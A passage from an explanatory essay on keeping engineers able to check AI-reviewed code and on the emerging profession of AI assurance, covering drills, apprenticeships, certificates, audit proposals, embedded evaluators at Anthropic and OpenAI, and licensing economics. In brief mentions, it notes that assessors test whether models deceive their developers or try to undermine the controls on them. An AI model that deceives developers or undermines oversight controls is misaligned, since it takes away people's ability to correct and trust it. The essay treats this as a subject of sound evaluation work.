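Nuclear power has rules for maintaining rarely used skills. According to Gan and Gan, US regulations require a licensed reactor operator to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the role every quarter. An operator who falls short must do 40 hours under supervision before returning. Operators also take a practical test every year and practise responding to specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary.

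A software company could require each approver to spend a similar 56 hours a quarter reviewing code without AI. That is about 11% of a full-time job, and at $100 an hour it would cost $5,600 per engineer each quarter. Most of those hours would be extra work, whereas a reactor operator's shifts have to be worked anyway. Hours are also a poor measure of skill, because someone can spend all 56 approving easy changes. Gan and Gan would therefore set the minimum according to how many errors people need to be able to find.

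A rule requiring practice may change little if nobody counts the hours of practice. In 2013 the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, a government auditor found that the regulator could not easily tell how often pilots did so.

Drills on real changes take up less extra time because the engineers also get useful work done. The team holds back the AI's findings until the engineer has finished reviewing, as Tufano and colleagues suggest for ordinary review. The AI still checks the change before it merges, so the drill doesn't weaken the protection. Comparing the two reviews also gives the engineer quick feedback, which may have helped people improve in the *Looks Fine to Me* experiment.

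Measuring skill takes more effort than exercising it. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound changes can distinguish people who find half the errors from people who find 90%. The same test can't reliably detect how much skill an engineer loses over one period. At 20 minutes per change, it would take one engineer 67 hours. Ten engineers could share it in less than a day each, but the company would then learn only their average.

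### Simulation and apprenticeship

Simulation lets people practise on rare faults. The shop could keep a copy of its system from before it fixed the gift card bug, and ask engineers who weren't involved to find out why some balances are negative. The exercise could include a manager who insists on releasing today, so that engineers also practise refusing. Gan and Gan cite a 2011 analysis of medical training, which found that simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training did.

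Catalini and colleagues are optimistic that AI can generate realistic exercises for each learner. It could produce more of them than senior engineers have time to write. But it may tend to invent the kinds of bug that AI reviewers already catch, and engineers most need practice at finding the bugs those reviewers miss. Old incidents caused by bugs that got past the AI reviewer would be better material.

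Required hours, drills and simulation work well for people who already have a job where they can use what they learn. They help beginners less, because beginners also need to learn how a real company's software came to be the way it is, which colleagues know what, and what customers do that nobody expected. Beginners could learn this in a paid apprenticeship, doing real work that agents could have done, with senior engineers reviewing it.

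Apprentices could still use AI. Shen and Tamkin's results suggest that they should ask it for explanations and try to fix their own errors before asking for help. An apprentice working on the shop's checkout might write by hand the code that locks a gift card, then break it on purpose, before supervising an agent that changes it.

Companies might prefer to hire experienced engineers whom someone else has trained rather than pay for apprenticeships. As an invented example, suppose an apprentice costs $110,000 a year, a senior engineer's teaching costs another $30,000, and agents could do the apprentice's work for $20,000. The company then spends an extra $120,000 a year, or $360,000 over a three-year apprenticeship. If half the apprentices leave when they finish, the extra cost is $720,000 for each one who stays. This calculation ignores the fact that apprentices become more useful as they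 learn.

If every company does that, there will eventually be nobody to hire. Companies could share the cost of training through an industry levy, or a government could subsidise it, since customers and competitors also benefit from a supply of people who can check software. An employer that expects to need engineers it can trust to sign off on software in 2035 has a reason to start training them before any such scheme exists, because they have to begin learning now.

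## Is AI oversight becoming a profession?

Before the people who will sign off on software in 2035 can be trained, someone has to decide what they should know and how to test them. In auditing and medicine, the profession decides this for all its members. Several organisations are now trying to build a profession for people who oversee AI, but their efforts mostly aren't aimed at software engineers.

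"AI oversight" covers two jobs. An approver works inside a product team, supervises AI reviewers and answers for the team's own code. The engineer who signs for the online shop's tax fix is an approver. An assessor comes from outside, examines an AI system or the company that built it, and tells customers, regulators or the public how far to trust it. An assessor might test whether a bank's loan-scoring system treats applicants fairly, or whether a new model deceives its developers.

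Nearly all the new codes, certificates and registers are for assessors, although there are far fewer assessors than software developers. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) estimates that about 12,500 people work in the country's whole AI assurance industry, whereas the United States has 1.7 million software developers.

### Britain starts with people

The roadmap compares three ways to raise the quality of outside assessment. A professional body could certify or register individual assessors. A certifier could approve particular processes, such as a test for bias. Or the UK Accreditation Service (UKAS), which judges whether certifiers and testing laboratories are competent, could accredit whole firms.

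The government chose to start with people. It thought certifying processes would be slow and expensive, and cited a cybersecurity scheme in which certification took six months to a year on average. Certifying a process might also suggest that experts agree on the best method when they don't. Accrediting firms requires published standards to judge them against, and few existed.

Certifying people doesn't entirely avoid this problem, because an examiner also needs to know what a good assessment looks like. The UK government conceded that setting up a regulated body straight away might be premature. It asked first for a code of ethics and a description of the skills needed, and suggested that certification could begin with AI auditors, whose work is more mature than the rest of the field.

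BCS, Britain's chartered institute for IT, leads the consortium doing this work. The consortium began in June 2026 for an initial year, with Emma McGuigan as chair. Its members include UKAS, the British Standards Institution, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI. In its first year, the consortium is supposed to produce a voluntary code of ethics, a registration process, a skills framework, and a list of the information assessors need from the companies they examine. BCS says the consortium will also recommend how the field might later become a formally recognised profession.

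The code, the framework and the list were still in progress in late September 2026, according to techUK's *One year on* (2026). techUK, the trade body that runs the consortium's industry advisory group, also noted that the field had no professional body to set and uphold standards. An assessor who did careless work could lose clients, but no such body could bar them from practising.

The government estimates that AI assurance added £1.01 billion to the British economy in 2024 and that more than 524 companies were active in it, though independent assessment firms made up only a small part. It says the market could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if people overcome the barriers to adopting AI. That would take growth of about 30% a year. At the consortium's launch, techUK's Sue Daley spoke of sixfold growth over a decade, which is about 20% a year. Both forecasts come from organisations that want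 the industry to grow, and they differ enough that both are probably best treated as rough guesses.

### What the certificates and standards test

Several organisations already sell credentials in AI oversight. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) offers a certificate in AI governance, and ISACA, an association of IT auditors, offers one in AI audit. Training companies certify "lead auditors" for ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard on how organisations should manage their AI. A 2025 companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001.

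| Certificate or standard | Applies to | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| IAPP's AI Governance Professional | Anyone who passes the exam | Knowledge of AI law, governance frameworks, and how to manage the development and use of AI |
| ISACA's Advanced in AI Audit | People who already hold an audit qualification | Knowledge of AI risk, how AI systems operate, and audit techniques |
| ISO/IEC 42001 lead auditor | People who audit AI management systems | Ability to plan, run and report an audit against the standard |
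| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation | Whether it has policies, named responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits for its AI |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | A certification body | Whether it has competent auditors and gives them enough time |

The IAPP and ISACA exams are multiple choice, so a candidate can pass without finding a fault in a working system. In 2025 the UK government found it hard to judge the quality of existing AI assurance certificates, and noted that no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of them.

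An organisation can also satisfy ISO/IEC 42001 without its AI being especially good, because the standard assesses how the organisation manages AI. Suppose the online shop applies for certification. The auditor looks for evidence that the shop has identified the risks of relying on an AI reviewer, put someone in charge of them and followed up incidents. The shop could pass with a reviewer that misses 65% of race conditions, as long as it had recorded the risk and decided what to do about it, so a customer can't judge the checkout code from the certificate. Certification is still useful, since a shop that has never measured its reviewer's misses might have to start.

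Accountants could assess AI systems under an existing standard, ISAE 3000, which covers assurance work other than audits of past accounts. Esther Mallowah, head of technology policy at the accountancy body ICAEW, argues in its *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025) that the standard can apply to AI but that people may need further guidance. ISAE 3000 explains how to gather evidence and report a conclusion, but it doesn't define a safe AI system, so assessors have to find criteria for that elsewhere.

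Published work on AI audits shows little agreement on those criteria. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed 58 documents on audits that examine how the parts of an AI system work together, or how the system fits its surroundings. At most two of the documents (fewer than 5%) referred to an established standard or certification. Together, the 58 described more than 28 approaches and 33 qualities to assess, and most of the audits had no independent outside auditor.

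Nearly two thirds of these documents proposed an audit method rather than applying an existing one, so they aren't a sample of all AI audits. Davis and colleagues also searched for them in November 2024, before ISO/IEC 42006 existed. Even so, anyone writing an exam for assessors then would have had little common practice to test.

### A proposal to audit AI companies, and their auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for overseeing the companies that build the most capable models. Independent auditors would get secure access to non-public information and check whether a company's claims about safety and security are true, and whether its practices meet its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would look at the whole company, including how it uses models it hasn't released.

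The plan has four levels of assurance. At level 1, roughly the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and mainly draw conclusions about particular systems. At level 2, they see more private information, take less on trust and assess risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 soon for the most advanced. Levels 3 and 4 would require monitoring companies continuously and detecting missing information more reliably, and nobody can yet do either well enough. An auditor at level 4 could rule out serious deception by the company.

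A lead auditor would take responsibility for the whole audit, including parts done by specialists, and couldn't own shares in the company being audited. Brundage and colleagues suggest lead auditors might also have to sign their findings, and cite evidence that this improves financial audits. An audit's conclusion would lapse once its assumptions no longer held, for instance after a major change to the model.

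It is hard for AI auditors to stay independent when they have so few clients. In other industries, rules often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. A firm that audited five AI companies for equal fees and did nothing else would get 20% from each. Many of the people with the right expertise also hold shares in AI companies. The proposal therefore calls for other ways to pay auditors, public disclosure of their interests, and waiting periods for people who move between a company and its auditor.

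It also calls for an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body modelled on the PCAOB, which inspects the auditors of US-listed companies. The body would inspect audits, fine auditors, withdraw their accreditation and write standards for governments to approve. The body could inspect an audit by giving a second auditor the same access and seeing whether they reach the same conclusion. Several governments could appoint and remove board members, so a change of leadership in one country would be less likely to make the inspections less strict.

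Under the plan by Brundage and colleagues, accredited auditors would first show basic competence in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, then add specialties such as cybersecurity or biosecurity. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work, because the field needs them. The plan has most of the parts of a profession, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that it lacks agreed criteria detailed enough to audit against. Some of its many authors work for organisations that assess or insure AI, so they have an interest in the market it would create.

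### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Some assessors now work inside the companies they examine. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had begun to give "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require them to remove certain sensitive information.

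Those removals can be extensive. On 5 November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

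Investors can't read a financial auditor's files either, so secrecy alone doesn't make METR's opinion worthless. But inspectors from the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, can read those files. METR has no equivalent inspector, so readers have to trust both METR's judgement and its account of what Anthropic removed.

There is some evidence that METR will disagree with its host in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

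OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, named the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the terms under which Apollo can publish its findings. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

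Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot that starts in early December. Transluce's staff will see a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally, but they can't publish results about internal models. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment beyond computing costs and facilities, and will publish which requests OpenAI refused. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

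Transluce states that this access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of that promise. Mowshowitz's post agrees, though it welcomes the choice of assessors. It also argues that Goodfire seems to be doing contract work rather than outside assessment, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

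A more basic objection is that all these assessors work only with the permission of the companies they assess. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that it has no authority Anthropic can't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably disqualify it. Social ties don't show that METR's conclusions are wrong, and a small field will have many of them. The lack of authority is a harder objection to answer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank has no power to remove its supervisors.

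### Do these jobs meet the tests of a profession?

The sociologist Harold Wilensky compared the histories of 18 American occupations in *The Professionalization of Everyone?* (1964). Typically, people began doing the work full time, then set up training, formed an association, won a licensing law and adopted a formal code of ethics. The order varied, but the list is useful for comparing assessors with approvers.

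| Step | Outside AI assessors | Engineers who approve AI-checked code |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time work | Yes, for a few thousand people | Usually part of a wider job |
| Training | Short courses and in-house training | Mostly learned on the job |
| Association | Several, none in charge | General societies for computing |
| Licence | None | The US software exam ended in 2019, and few engineers had needed it |
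| Code of ethics | A voluntary one in progress in Britain | A general code for software engineers |

Assessors have started most of these steps, while approvers have hardly begun any as a separate occupation. But Wilensky doubted that many occupations that followed the steps would become true professions. An occupation also has to persuade the public that its members have skills that others lack and will put good work ahead of their own interests. He thought this was especially hard for employees whose managers control their work, as approvers' managers usually do.

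Andrew Abbott's *The System of Professions* (1988) puts more weight on competition between occupations for control of a kind of work, which Abbott called "jurisdiction". One group's gain is often another's loss. This describes AI assessment well, since privacy specialists, IT auditors and accountants all have a certificate or standard to offer. In statements that BCS published when the British consortium launched, the Chartered Quality Institute wanted AI assurance to rest on quality management, while the National Physical Laboratory wanted it to rest on measurement. These groups can cooperate on a code of ethics, but a skills framework will have to favour some kinds of expertise over others.

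Approvers face a different rival, the AI reviewer. Abbott divided professional work into diagnosing a problem, reasoning about it and treating it. A profession is most secure when the reasoning takes judgement, because anyone can take over routine work. AI reviewers have already taken over many routine diagnoses. The work left to approvers, such as noticing that the gift card change let two checkouts spend the same money, takes judgement but also depends on knowing the product. One approver may need to know about tax and another about medical devices. They share a real but still small body of knowledge about how AI reviewers fail and how to measure those failures.

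### When entry rules raise quality

A rule about who may do a job can improve the work, make it scarcer, or both. When customers can't tell good work from bad, skilled practitioners can't charge more than poor ones, so some skilled ones leave and average quality falls. In 1979 the economist Hayne Leland showed that a minimum standard can help by keeping the worst practitioners out. It helps most when customers care a lot about quality and improving it costs little. But a profession that sets its own standard tends to set it too high, because its members earn more when there are fewer of them.

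Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger found in 2013 that American workers who needed a licence earned about 18% more than similar workers who did not. A White House review in 2015 found that stricter licensing went with higher prices in nine of eleven studies, but with better quality in only two of twelve. In an online market for home improvement work, Farronato and colleagues (2020) found that customers focused much more on prices and reviews than on licences, and that stricter state rules went with higher prices but not with more satisfied customers.

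Licensing has sometimes saved lives, though. Anderson and colleagues (2020) found that deaths among mothers fell by roughly 7% where American states and cities began to license midwives in the early twentieth century. Midwives differed from house painters in ways consistent with Leland's argument, since mothers couldn't easily judge a midwife's skill in advance, mistakes could kill, and basic hygiene was easy to teach and test.

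The case for entry rules applies fairly well to outside AI assessors. The public can't see the evidence that Anthropic redacted, so it has no easy way to tell a careful assessment from a careless one. But few people can examine a frontier model, and if an exam kept out half of them, companies would wait longer for audits or get less thorough ones. Inspecting finished assessments, as Brundage and colleagues propose, would protect readers without excluding people in advance.

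An employer is better placed than the public to judge an approver's work. It can review every approval, plant defects to see what the engineer catches, and replace the engineer. But it may not bother if customers bear most of the losses. Unlike a licence, legal liability would make the company pay for failures.

### Should approvers need a licence?

The best argument for a licence is that it would make an engineer's refusal harder to bypass. If one engineer refuses to approve the gift card change, the shop's manager can ask a colleague. If the law required a licensed approver, the colleague would also risk losing a licence by approving it. A licensing board could also stop someone who approved dangerous code without reading it from doing the same at another company, whereas an employer can only dismiss them.

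However, nobody has agreed on what a licensed approver should know. The exam would have to cover AI reviewers that can improve greatly in five months, and an engineer who passed it might still know nothing about the subject the software deals with, such as sales tax. A licence also wouldn't give engineers more time. An engineer with 40 changes to approve and time to examine nine would be in the same position with a licence, except that the company could blame someone with a credential. A long qualifying period could also discourage beginners, who already have trouble getting hired.

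The price of a licence would matter where a sign-off gains the company little. Suppose a licence raised an approver's cost by 18%, from $100 an hour to $118. In the earlier example, a fifteen-minute sign-off gained the company $5 on a change whose failure would cost $15,000. The licence would add $4.50 to the cost of that sign-off, leaving a gain of 50 cents unless licensed engineers caught more problems.

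For a change whose failure would cost $500,000, the licence would add $18 to the cost of an hour's examination. With the same 2% chance that a defect remains, the extra $18 would pay for itself if the licence raised the share of remaining defects caught by just 0.18 percentage points, or about one more in every 550. This leaves out delays caused by a shortage of licensed engineers, and research on other occupations suggests that even that small improvement is not assured. Still, the calculation suggests that requiring a licence for everyone who merges code would be wasteful, while requiring one for people who release dangerous software might be worth the cost.

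If a government did want such a licence, it could require one only for the person who approves a release of software that could kill, such as the program in an insulin pump. Instead of relying on a multiple-choice exam, it could have approvers review realistic code changes every year, with planted defects of a kind that current AI reviewers miss, much as American technologists read test slides for signs of cervical cancer. Unlike most American engineering licences, this one would have to cover companies' own employees.

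A rule like that would not cover the online shop's tax fix. The shop's customers would gain more from an easy way to get their money back, which would also give the shop its own reason to choose an approver who understands sales tax.
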